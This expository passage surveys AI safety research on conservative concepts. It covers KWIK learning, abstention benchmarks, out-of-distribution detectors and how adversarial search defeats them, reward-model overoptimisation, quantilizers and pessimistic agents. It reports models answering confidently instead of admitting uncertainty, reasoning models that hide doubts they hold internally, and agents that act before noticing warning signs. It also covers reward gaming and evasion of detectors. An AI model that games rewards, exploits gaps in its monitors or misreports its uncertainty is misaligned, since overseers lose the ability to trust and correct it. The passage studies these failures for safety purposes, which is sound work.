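The tightest-fit rule refuses every doubtful case, but a learner could ask about it instead. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the KWIK framework for this, for situations where the learner's own behaviour affects which cases it meets. An adversary chooses the true rule from a known set of hypotheses and then chooses each case. The learner either gives an answer or replies "I don't know", in which case it finds out the correct answer. A single wrong answer makes the run a failure, and the number of "I don't know" replies must stay within a fixed bound.

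The adversary can pick any case, so the guarantee also covers cases that an intensive search would find. Taylor and colleagues want safety-critical systems to make no significant mistakes after a certain period, and they cite KWIK as a precedent for this standard.

The simplest KWIK method keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit the answers so far. If they agree about a case, the learner outputs their shared prediction. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know" and receives the correct answer, which eliminates at least one of them. With 1,024 hypotheses, this can happen up to 1,023 times. A learner that may guess can follow the majority instead. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the hypotheses, so it makes at most 10 mistakes.

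The worst case for the cautious method is plausible. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 ingredients is poisonous. For each new ingredient, one hypothesis labels it poisonous and the others label it safe, so the learner has to ask. If the poison comes last, the learner asks 1,023 times. A learner that follows the majority makes at most one mistake here, but that mistake may be serving the poison.

Some sets of hypotheses require far fewer "I don't know" replies. If the answer is a weighted sum of *d* known quantities and the learner must find the weights, Li and colleagues show that *d* such replies are enough, because the learner can work out the rest by algebra. Random noise in the answers greatly increases the number of replies needed, and the bound they report grows roughly as *d*³/ε⁴, where ε is the error the designer will tolerate. Even for a single biased coin, their method replies "I don't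 know" up to 738 times before it is 95% sure of the probability of heads to within 0.05.

Treating the two kinds of error differently helps a great deal when learning rules of the form "A and B and C." With *n* yes-or-no features, a KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" on the order of 2^(*n*/2) times. A learner that answers "no" whenever it is in doubt makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, all of them refusals of good cases. For 40 features, that is at most 41 wrong refusals, compared with about a million questions. The second learner is using the tightest-fit rule, since rules of this form are closed under intersection. If wrong refusals do little harm, accepting them is much better than asking that many questions. But someone has to tell the learner when it has refused a good case, or it will keep refusing it.

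KWIK also requires the true rule to be among the learner's hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the training photographs, the Soviet tanks all appear on sunny days and the American tanks on cloudy ones, so the network learns to judge brightness. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would output "I don't know" for an American tank in sunshine, and a person could correct it. If brightness were its only hypothesis, it would label the tank Soviet without asking. Researchers have developed a version of KWIK that tolerates some errors in the hypotheses, but according to Taylor and colleagues it may need exponentially many labels even when the hypotheses are linear.

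### Waiting for every hypothesis to agree

A learner that gets all its labelled examples in advance can apply the same test of agreement. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed this in 2010 as a form of selective classification, in which a learner may decline to answer. Their learner answers only when every hypothesis that fits the examples gives the same answer. If the true rule is among the hypotheses and the labels are correct, its answers are never wrong, even in unusual cases. However, declining to answer reduces its coverage, the share of cases it answers.

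For a class closed under intersection, the tightest-fit rule accepts exactly the cases that all the remaining hypotheses accept, because the tightest fit lies inside every other concept that fits. For boxes, the "unambiguously positive" cases that Taylor and colleagues suggested using are therefore those in the smallest box around the positive examples. Requiring all the remaining hypotheses to agree also works for discs, where the accepted region is the overlap of all the discs that fit and need not be a disc itself.

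Waiting for agreement can take many more examples than picking any one hypothesis that fits. Let |*H*| be the number of hypotheses. By the bound in Natarajan's paper, a learner that picks one needs at most

(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))/ε

random examples to have an error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ. A similar argument covers the learner that waits for agreement, but it has to allow for every possible set of remaining hypotheses, and there are up to 2^|*H*| of these. To answer all but a share ε of cases, it is enough to have

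(|*H*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples. With 1,024 hypotheses and ε = δ = 0.05, the first formula gives about 200 and the second about 14,300.

For flexible classes such as convex shapes, requiring full agreement may make the learner decline almost every case, even ordinary ones. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2020. Their learner receives labelled ordinary examples and a batch of unlabelled test cases that an adversary may have chosen, and it sees the whole batch before deciding which cases to answer. They proved that if the class isn't too flexible and there is enough data, the learner can decline few ordinary cases and make few errors on the cases it answers. Adam Kalai and Varun Kanade showed in 2021 that this kind of learning is computationally equivalent to reliable learning, in which the learner must keep one kind of error close to zero.

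This is an advance for a spam filter, whose users can tolerate a few errors. It is less reassuring for an AI that searches for extreme options, because a 1% error rate among 10,000 accepted burritos allows for 100 poisoned ones, and the AI has to find only one of them.

### Making new members of an unknown category

An AI that has to make a burrito only needs to produce one that is right, not classify every possible burrito. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) that producing new members of a category can be possible even when identifying the category is not. In their model, an adversary picks a target from a list of infinite sets and reveals its members one by one, in any order, so that each eventually appears. The paper calls these sets languages because language models inspired the work, but the sets can contain anything. The learner never sees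 a negative example or finds out whether its answers were right.

Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 studied learners that try to name the target in this situation. A learner succeeds "in the limit" if, after some finite time, it is always right. Gold and Angluin showed that success in the limit is impossible for many lists, including quite simple ones.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate the problem with sequences of evenly spaced whole numbers that continue for ever, either upwards or in both directions. The adversary reveals the numbers from 0 upwards, then adds −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "everything from −1 up". It then adds −2, continues until the learner guesses "everything from −2 up", and so on. If the learner ever fails to make the expected guess, the adversary continues upwards for ever, and the expected guess would have been correct. If the learner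 always makes it, the adversary eventually reveals every whole number, and the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely often.

Producing new members of the same sets is easy. A learner that has seen 3 and 13 can safely offer 23, 33 and 43, because every set on the list that contains 3 and 13 also contains those numbers. This is the tightest-fit rule again, since the learner offers only numbers that belong to every remaining candidate set.

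Sometimes the sets that fit the examples have no unseen number in common. For instance, Kleinberg and Mullainathan add an arbitrary finite collection of stray numbers to each set. All the examples so far might then be strays, so no new number is certain to belong. In this case, they take the two largest numbers seen so far and add the gap between them to the larger. The result always belongs to the set once the adversary has revealed all the strays and gone well beyond them.

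They also found a method for any list whose candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step *t*, the learner looks at the first *t* candidates and discards those that don't fit the examples. A remaining candidate is "critical" if it lies inside every earlier one that remains. Each critical candidate therefore lies inside the one before it, and the learner produces a new member of the last and narrowest. Simply trying the candidates in order doesn't work, because the learner may get stuck on one that is too broad, which no positive example can rule out. Eventually the target is among the first *t* candidates and stays critical. From then on, the narrowest critical candidate is either the target or a part of it, so every new answer is correct.

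Nobody knows when this point has come, which is a problem for safety. The learner makes only finitely many mistakes, but there is no general limit on how many, and any of them could be a poisoned burrito. A finite list of candidates is much safer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that the learner then needs only one more example than the size of the largest finite overlap among the candidates. Suppose one candidate contains the odd numbers, and the other contains the even numbers plus 1, 3 and 5. They share three numbers, so after four different examples the learner can keep producing correct members indefinitely. Both guarantees require the target to be on the list.

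### What this costs in breadth

The general method stays correct by restricting its output to narrower and narrower parts of the target. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a learner that produces only powers of 10 when the target is all the positive whole numbers. It is never wrong, but the share of the target it covers falls towards zero. This may not matter to someone who needs just one burrito, but it does if the useful members are outside the part the learner covers.

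Researchers measure breadth by putting the target's members in order, for instance by importance, and finding what share of the first *n* the learner can be sure to keep producing before the adversary reveals them as *n* grows. In 2025, Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei found a method that guarantees at least an eighth, and they later raised this to a half. A learner that makes no random choices can't guarantee more, even if it knows the target, because the adversary can reveal half of the members first. By this measure, such a learner can therefore guarantee as much in the long run without knowing the target as it could if it knew it. Cai and colleagues reached the same figure with a simpler method. They also showed that a learner that makes random choices can cover 1 − 1/e of the target, or about 63%, if the adversary has to decide in advance the order in which it reveals members.

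Tolerating some errors doesn't always increase breadth. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) considered learners that may keep making mistakes forever at a limited rate. This makes generation possible for some uncountable collections. But they also constructed a collection for which no learner can guarantee to cover more than a vanishing share of the target, whatever error rate the designer accepts, even though a learner can eventually avoid all errors.

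Good average coverage can also hide large gaps. Deleting the numbers from 2^*k* to 2^*k* + *k* for every *k* leaves almost all whole numbers by the usual measure, but the gaps grow without limit. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) therefore measured coverage in every sufficiently large region, with similar members placed close together. They proved that for some lists of candidates, every learner that eventually stops making mistakes must leave arbitrarily large regions of the target almost empty.

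*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (November 2026) gave the exact best coverage for each target when the members lie along a line. This can be anything from zero to a half, depending on the list, and a single learner can achieve it for every target on the list. In two or more dimensions, a learner that does as well as possible on one target may have to do worse on another, so the designer has to decide which targets matter most before knowing which one is real.

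## How trained neural networks treat unfamiliar cases

An ordinary neural network that sorts pictures into categories assigns every possible picture to one of them, including pictures of things absent from its training data, whereas the tightest-fit rule rejects everything outside the region its examples cover. Taylor and colleagues called such networks "notoriously overconfident" in 2016, and researchers have since found many ways to make them flag unfamiliar inputs. These methods work fairly well on obviously strange inputs but miss many that resemble the training data, and a deliberate search can usually find inputs they fail to flag.

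### Why every input gets a label

For each category *k* that it knows, a classifier computes a score *z*(*k*), called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

*p*(*k*) = e^*z*(*k*) / [e^*z*(1) + … + e^*z*(*K*)]

The network's output probabilities always add up to 1 over the *K* known categories, so it cannot answer "none of these". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to tell trucks from cars. If a dog shares some of the features that separate trucks from cars, the network may label it a truck with high confidence, because its training did not require it to learn how dogs differ from both.

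Moving further from the training data can make this worse. With two categories, a difference of 2 between the logits gives a probability of 88%. If an input moves five times as far from the boundary and the difference grows in proportion, to 10, the probability rises to 99.995%. Matthias Hein and colleagues showed in 2019 that a common type of network, made of linear pieces, behaves like this far enough out in almost every direction.

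### Scores for unfamiliarity

The usual remedy scores inputs for familiarity and rejects any that fall below a threshold. Researchers conventionally set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass, called FPR95. Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so 50% is no better than chance. The 95% convention fixes wrongful refusals at 5% and puts no limit on false positives, which is the reverse of what a conservative concept needs.

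The simplest score is the network's confidence, meaning its largest softmax probability. But confidence can be low either because several known labels might apply or because none does. Li and colleagues tested confidence scores on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Many of the photographs show several labelled things, so a network is rightly unsure which label to give even though the photographs are familiar. Confidence scores distinguished these from unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of only about 60%. On pictures of striped textures, which the networks had not learned to classify, the scores did about as well as chance. Across 14 networks, the average FPR95 of confidence-based scores was over 60%.

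Distance scores use the network's features instead, the list of numbers it computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis score, for example, finds the average features *μ*(*c*) of each category *c* and measures how far a new input's features *e*(*x*) are from the nearest average:

*s*(*x*) = −min over *c* of (*e*(*x*) − *μ*(*c*)) Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − *μ*(*c*))ᵀ

The matrix Σ records how much familiar features vary, so a deviation counts for more in features that vary little. This is much like drawing the burrito boundary loosely for salt and tightly for toxin, and it has the same weakness, because the features may not capture the toxin. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped with the cats', and the AUROC was 53.7%.

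Irrelevant features cause further errors. Li and colleagues raised the average AUROC by more than 10 percentage points when they used advance knowledge of the unfamiliar pictures to pick out the most useful directions among the features. But directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar pictures made detection worse on others. According to *CORE* (2026), scores based on features also vary more between network designs than other scores do.

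A density model estimates how probable each input is under the training data and rejects improbable ones. Li and colleagues give a simple case in which a better model makes a worse detector. Familiar cases follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar cases gives an AUROC of about 86%, because it assigns −2 the same probability as 2. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, gives about 92%, because it assigns lower probabilities to higher numbers. But choosing the wrong model would require knowing where the unfamiliar cases were. Density also depends on the scale of measurement, as it did for the screwdrivers.

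Training on outliers supplies some of that knowledge. The trainers collect unfamiliar pictures and either penalise the network unless it gives every known category the same probability on them, or add an "other" category. Li and colleagues taught a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It then classed bottles and cans as "other" but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The burrito trainers had the same difficulty with their list of poisons. Penalising a network for confidence on outliers also lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures by over 10%.

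Another idea is to train several networks and reject any input they disagree on, much like the learner that waits for every hypothesis to agree. But Li and colleagues point out that more training data makes plausible networks converge, so they also agree more on unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the amount of familiar data grew. The guarantees in learning theory don't apply here because every hypothesis assigns every input to one of three categories.

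### Near and far

OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, separates "near" unfamiliar data, which resemble the familiar categories, from "far" data, which don't. *AOE* (2026) and *BootOOD* (2025) include results for older detectors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small pictures in 10 and 100 categories. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a newer detector that uses a model trained on both images and text. The newer detector's figures come from one near set, NINCO, and one far set, Textures, while the older detectors' figures are averages over several sets.

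| Detector | Familiar data | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 48.2% | 90.7% | 31.7% | *AOE* |
| Softmax confidence | CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 54.8% | 77.8% | 58.7% | *AOE* |
| GRAM | CIFAR-10 | 52.6% | 93.5% | 69.7% | 69.3% | *BootOOD* |
| Image-and-text detector | ImageNet | 84.2% | 60.9% | 96.7% | 18.2% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |

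The newer detector is good at rejecting textures, but it still accepts most of the near pictures. Average error rates over near and far data hide this difference, and even these averages are high. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average FPR95 of 42.05% for the best detector in one ImageNet comparison. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) reports 40.50% with a strong pretrained network. At these rates, a detector accepts about two in five unfamiliar pictures.

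No detector is best in every case. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that had the same design and training pictures but different training methods. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, ranked second overall but was barely better than chance on near CIFAR-10 data. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard network, and then declined slightly. The match between detector and training method accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, so a designer can't safely choose a detector from a ranking that used someone else's network.

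Some apparent failures come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a near benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a category from the training data. Correcting this error raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. But the paper treats the benchmarks that Li and colleagues used as clean, so the error doesn't explain their results.

### Language models and missing information

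A language model can write "I don't know", but it also has to do so at the right times. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with over 35,000 questions that had no definite answer as asked. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The question is an ordinary one, so a detector of unusual inputs might well fail to flag it.

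Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. In two models, abstention was 24% lower on average after training for reasoning. When Kirichenko and colleagues let a reasoning model reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The written reasoning often contained doubts but ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models detect unsolvable problems internally but don't report this in their answers.

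The usual reward gives a network little reason to abstain on unfamiliar cases. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 1% chance of success has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. Giving abstention a reward *c* between 0 and 1 makes a guess worthwhile only if its chance of success is above *c*. But Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that standard training methods handle this reward badly. In a maze with a distant goal and an easily reached safe square, a reward of 0.4 for the safe square soon taught the agent to go there every time. Once an agent almost always does one thing, it rarely tries anything else, and the training signal that might change its behaviour fades.

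Arora and colleagues instead maximised

(1 − *c*) log P(success) + *c* log(1 − P(error))

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, which keeps the training signal from vanishing. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. Training for reasoning therefore doesn't have to stop a model from abstaining. But a model that was wrong on 79.1% of the problems can have solved at most 20.9%, so the cautious version solved at most 17.8%, and at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong.

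Newer models do better when the facts are plainly missing from a text. *SAGE-QA* (2026) used 10,000 questions about short passages, some of which didn't contain the answer. Gemini and Claude models answered between 8.5% and 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, while open-weight models without extra training answered 29% to 51%. In *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), Claude 4.5 Haiku replied "I don't know" to 79.4% of unanswerable questions and Qwen2.5-32B to 23.7%. Every model in that paper did worst on underspecified questions.

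*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 6,069 instructions that a robot should query or decline. The best model abstained on 39.0% of them. When an instruction could refer to several objects in view, such as "the wooden block" in a room with many, the models abstained only 2.6% of the time and usually picked one. GPT-5.4 models abstained less when they used more reasoning effort. Adding a policy on abstention and some examples to the prompt raised one robot planner's abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6%. This change is easy to make, but every instruction in the test called for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%.

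*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) closed this loophole with 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair contained a task that the agent should carry out and the same task with one change that meant it should abstain. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but it got both tasks right in only 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% of the time when they should have abstained. They were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to report information.

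When the problem became apparent only partway through a task, 74% of the agents' failures to abstain happened after a tool had already returned the warning sign. Seven models also cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions were contradictory, by which point refusing could no longer help the passenger.

### The usual answer for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to catch cases where a network's input and answer both look normal but the internal processing that connects them is unusual. Engineers run the network on cases they trust and model the normal pattern of its internal activity. They then flag any new case that produces a very different pattern, even if the answer is the same. For example, a system might normally report a sandwich in the room because its internal signals represent bread on a table. If it gave the same report while its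 signals represented a printed picture in front of the camera, a good detector would flag the case.

This partly meets Arbital's requirement that boundaries follow the causes of what the AI sees. But the detector can only pick up causes that affect the network's internal activity. If a network sees only images, a poisoned burrito produces the same internal activity as a wholesome one that looks identical, so this kind of detector can't tell them apart either.

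In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detectors on models with deliberately built-in quirks, using many kinds of internal features and many scoring rules. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They thought the technique might be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes use would probably need better detectors and tests.

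*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses internal activity for a narrower purpose. A simple probe predicts from it whether a question is answerable, and the system then answers, abstains or asks for clarification. In tests on four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, this worked nearly as well as telling the system which questions were underspecified. However, the probe detects a kind of problem its designers had already identified, whereas an anomaly detector is supposed to catch problems nobody has thought of. The paper notes that a question with a missing fact and a question nobody can answer may not produce the same internal signal.

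### When something searches for the gap

All these error rates are averages over unfamiliar cases that researchers collected or wrote. An AI that searches through many options is much more likely to find at least one that the detector wrongly admits. If a detector admits 40% of unfamiliar options, as the best image detectors above do, an AI that tries ten at random has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one through.

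A directed search for errors is far more efficient than trying random changes. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to a picture too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify it. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained in 2014 why such adversarial examples are easy to find. For example, suppose a score is a weighted sum of the roughly 150,000 numbers in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Random changes of 0.01 to each number mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.04. If every change instead has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up and the score shifts by 15. A detector can therefore be very reliable under natural noise and still fail against deliberately chosen changes of the same size.

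When a detector is added, the search for adversarial examples can be adjusted to fool it too. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed this in 2017 by defeating ten detection methods. The main defence has been adversarial training, which retrains the network on such examples with correct labels. The comparison by Krumpl and colleagues gives little support to an Arbital commenter's suggestion that this might produce more conservative concepts. Most of the less accurate networks in the comparison had undergone adversarial training, and among these networks lower accuracy tended to go with worse detection of unfamiliar pictures.

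The same thing happens with reward models, networks that predict how highly people would rate a piece of text. Developers use them to train language models, because asking people about every output would take too long. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then searched for text that the smaller ones rated highly. The predicted rating kept rising, but the true rating rose and then fell. When the search simply generated many answers and kept the one with the highest predicted rating, the gain in true rating followed the formula

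*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The true rating peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and beyond *α*/*β* the search does more harm than good. Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the decline. A penalty for moving away from ordinary answers slowed the process, but it didn't clearly improve the true rating at a given distance.

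Rewards that a program can check avoid some errors of a learned reward model but can have their own gaps. Kirichenko and colleagues followed the language model Tülu 3 through successive stages of training and found that it abstained less often after the last stage, which rewarded answers a program could verify. They suspect that a clear-cut reward for correct answers leads models to give definite answers even when a question has none.

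## Planning through familiar means

A conservative planner prefers familiar means, which is why the kitchen robot avoided oven cleaner. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI that plans this way gets a burrito by buying ingredients from a shop and cooking them, as people do, rather than by building nanomachinery to assemble one. In another example, an AI watches human players run around in a video game and then has to move a box to the far end of a room. It could fly, but it moves the box along the ground because that is how the players moved.

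Conservative planning is meant to back up other safeguards without crippling the AI. Suppose the designers penalise large impacts, but their measure of impact has a loophole, and the AI finds a plan to dismantle stars for materials and turn all the matter within reach into pink-painted cars. Nobody has ever approved anything like dismantling stars, so a conservative planner wouldn't do it automatically.

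### Avoiding unfamiliar steps or asking about them

An AI can search for a plan with few or no unfamiliar steps, or it can make a plan and then flag the unfamiliar steps for the user to check. Arbital treats these as separate problems. Flagging makes sense when the unfamiliar plan is better in some other way. For example, a nanomachine might make the burrito with fewer side effects than any kitchen could, and the user would then only have to approve the nanomachine.

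Optimisation pressure also affects the two designs differently. A search that minimises the number of unfamiliar steps will tend to find steps that its measure wrongly counts as familiar. A checker that only examines finished plans creates no such tendency, as long as the planner doesn't keep trying until nothing is flagged. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky calls for this separation in general, so that the parts of a system that evaluate safety don't steer its search. But flagging leaves the user to judge whether the flagged steps are safe, and someone who couldn't have designed a nanomachine may not be able to tell whether it is safe.

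Both designs can miss dangerous combinations. People often clean with bleach, and they often clean with ammonia, but the two together give off a toxic gas. A planner that checks each step separately would flag neither step. It could compare longer parts of the plan with what people have done before, but longer parts are less likely to match anything. If it compares whole plans in full detail, every new plan is unfamiliar, and the AI can't use any of them, like the learner that accepts only 3, 5, 13 and 19.

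An example shows why the 2022 list warns against the least surprising plan. Suppose a cook salts the water on 60% of evenings, chosen independently. The most probable record of 100 evenings has salt on every one, because salt is the likelier choice each time. But the probability of that record is only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, and anyone who knew the cook would find it bizarre. A typical record has salt on about 60 evenings. An AI that always takes the likeliest step can therefore end up with a plan that no person would carry out. Picking at random from the things people might do avoids this.

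### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, first author on the 2016 agenda, developed a formal method based on random choice, called a quantilizer. It starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected utility, its own estimate of how good each one is, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 1 it imitates the person, and as *q* approaches zero it tends toward picking the best action the person might conceivably take.

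*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random pick is almost certainly safe, even though nobody has inspected it.

The guarantee takes two lines to derive. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions outside the best fraction get probability zero. For those inside, the quantilizer divides the original probability by *q* so that the total is still 1. An action on the borderline gets at most that much, so for every action

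*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

Now let *h*(*a*) be the harm an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under *Q* ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under *D*

If ordinary cooks poison somebody once in a million dinners, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that starts from their behaviour does so at most once in 10,000 dinners. This limit holds however wrong the utility function is, and nobody has to specify which poisons to avoid. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

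The same inequality limits how useful a quantilizer can be. If people succeed at a task once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 succeeds at most once in 100. For reliable success, the designer would have to lower *q* to 1/10,000, and the harm could then be 10,000 times that of the trusted distribution. If people never do something, the quantilizer never does it either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimisation because they restrict all of an agent's planning, not just the dangerous part. It describes training that ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon as more promising, and cites work by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues in which such training, combined with feedback from an approver, stopped language-model agents from gaming their reward over several steps.

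MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor of 1/*q* can apply again at every choice. If a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that chooses afresh each time can make it a million times as likely. A designer can avoid this by having the quantilizer choose a whole plan at once, but this requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

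An older worry about agents that settle for "good enough" is that they might build a maximiser to do the job for them. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the trusted distribution gives that action a very low probability.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the case where the utility function overlooks benefits as well as harms. Suppose 1% of recipes do 99 units of unmeasured harm and the other 99% do one unit of unmeasured good. These effects cancel out on average, so the trusted distribution looks harmless. But if the harmful recipes also score highest, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 always picks a harmful one. When unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

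Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with a flawed reward. One was a pinball game in which a player can run up the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. Another rewarded a hopping robot for how far it leaned forward, and the agent that maximised this reward fell over. In all three tasks, the quantilizers beat the maximiser, which scored well on the flawed reward and badly on the true one. However, plain imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two of the tasks, including pinball, the only one for which the theory gives a guarantee. On the hopping robot, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat imitation. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that imitated the best recorded games, so they only approximated the method in the proof.

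### Planning for the worst plausible world

A quantilizer limits harm by choosing at random, while the agent described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) does so by allowing for its own uncertainty when it plans. It keeps many models of how the world works and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. To choose a plan, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold *β*, then judges each plan by how well it does in whichever of those models is worst for that plan.

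For example, suppose the kitchen robot has four models of what happens to plates. The scores below, from 0 to 1, are invented.

| Model | Probability | Score for oven cleaner | Score for hot water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oven cleaner rinses off completely | 60% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Oven cleaner leaves a faint smell | 25% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Oven cleaner leaves poison | 12% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Any liquid makes the glaze poisonous | 3% | 0 | 0 |

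A robot that chooses by average score uses oven cleaner, which averages 0.825 against 0.57 for hot water. A pessimistic robot with *β* = 0.8 does the same, because it considers only the top two models, which together cover 85%. With *β* = 0.95 it also considers the third model. The worst score is then 0 for oven cleaner and 0.5 for hot water, so it uses hot water. With *β* = 0.99 it considers all four models, and every plan has a worst score of 0, so it hands the decision to a mentor, who might be a person or a program already known to be safe.

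The agent also defers when it thinks the mentor might do much better. At each step it samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the agent's own worst-case score by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin between two actions and one earns twice the reward, the agent comes to favour that one.

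Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Take any such event, and imagine a model of the world that is exactly right until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen can count against this model, because its predictions so far are the same as those of the true one. If *β* is high enough, the agent includes it among the models it considers, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case score of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers to the mentor. The probability that it never causes the event for the first time is at least

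1 − (1 − *β*)/(*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the probability it first gave to the true model, and *c* is how probable the imagined model was at first compared with the true one. The designers don't have to define the event or even think of it. It only has to be simple enough for programs of the kind the agent considers to recognise.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If *w* is 1% and *c* is 0.1%, a guarantee of 99% requires *β* = 0.9999999, and at *β* = 0.95 the formula guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter point out that watching the mentor for a long time first would raise *w*. The theorem applies to harmless new events as well as disasters, so an agent this cautious may need the mentor for almost anything new. The theorem also requires the true model to be among those the agent considers, and for a rich set of models no computer could carry out the calculation. The performance results cover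 only the long run, so a designer can't use them to predict how many questions the agent will ask in the first year.

### When the imitation itself is unsure

Developers of language models already use a rough version of familiar means. They first train a model to predict text that people wrote, and then reward it for good answers while penalising it for departing from the original model. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

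KL = sum over actions of *p*(*a*) ln[*p*(*a*)/*b*(*a*)]

where *p* is the new policy and *b* is the original one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An agent that always takes an action to which the original model gave a probability of 1 in 1,000 has departed by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A quantilizer can depart from its trusted distribution by at most ln(1/*q*), which is 4.6 nats for *q* = 0.01, so the two methods are closely related.

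Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the penalty becomes unreliable when the original model only imitates the people the designers trust. In a new situation, a good imitator should be unsure what those people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. An agent seeking reward can then choose one of those actions every time.

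Suppose a person never takes some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because the person's probability of taking the action is zero.

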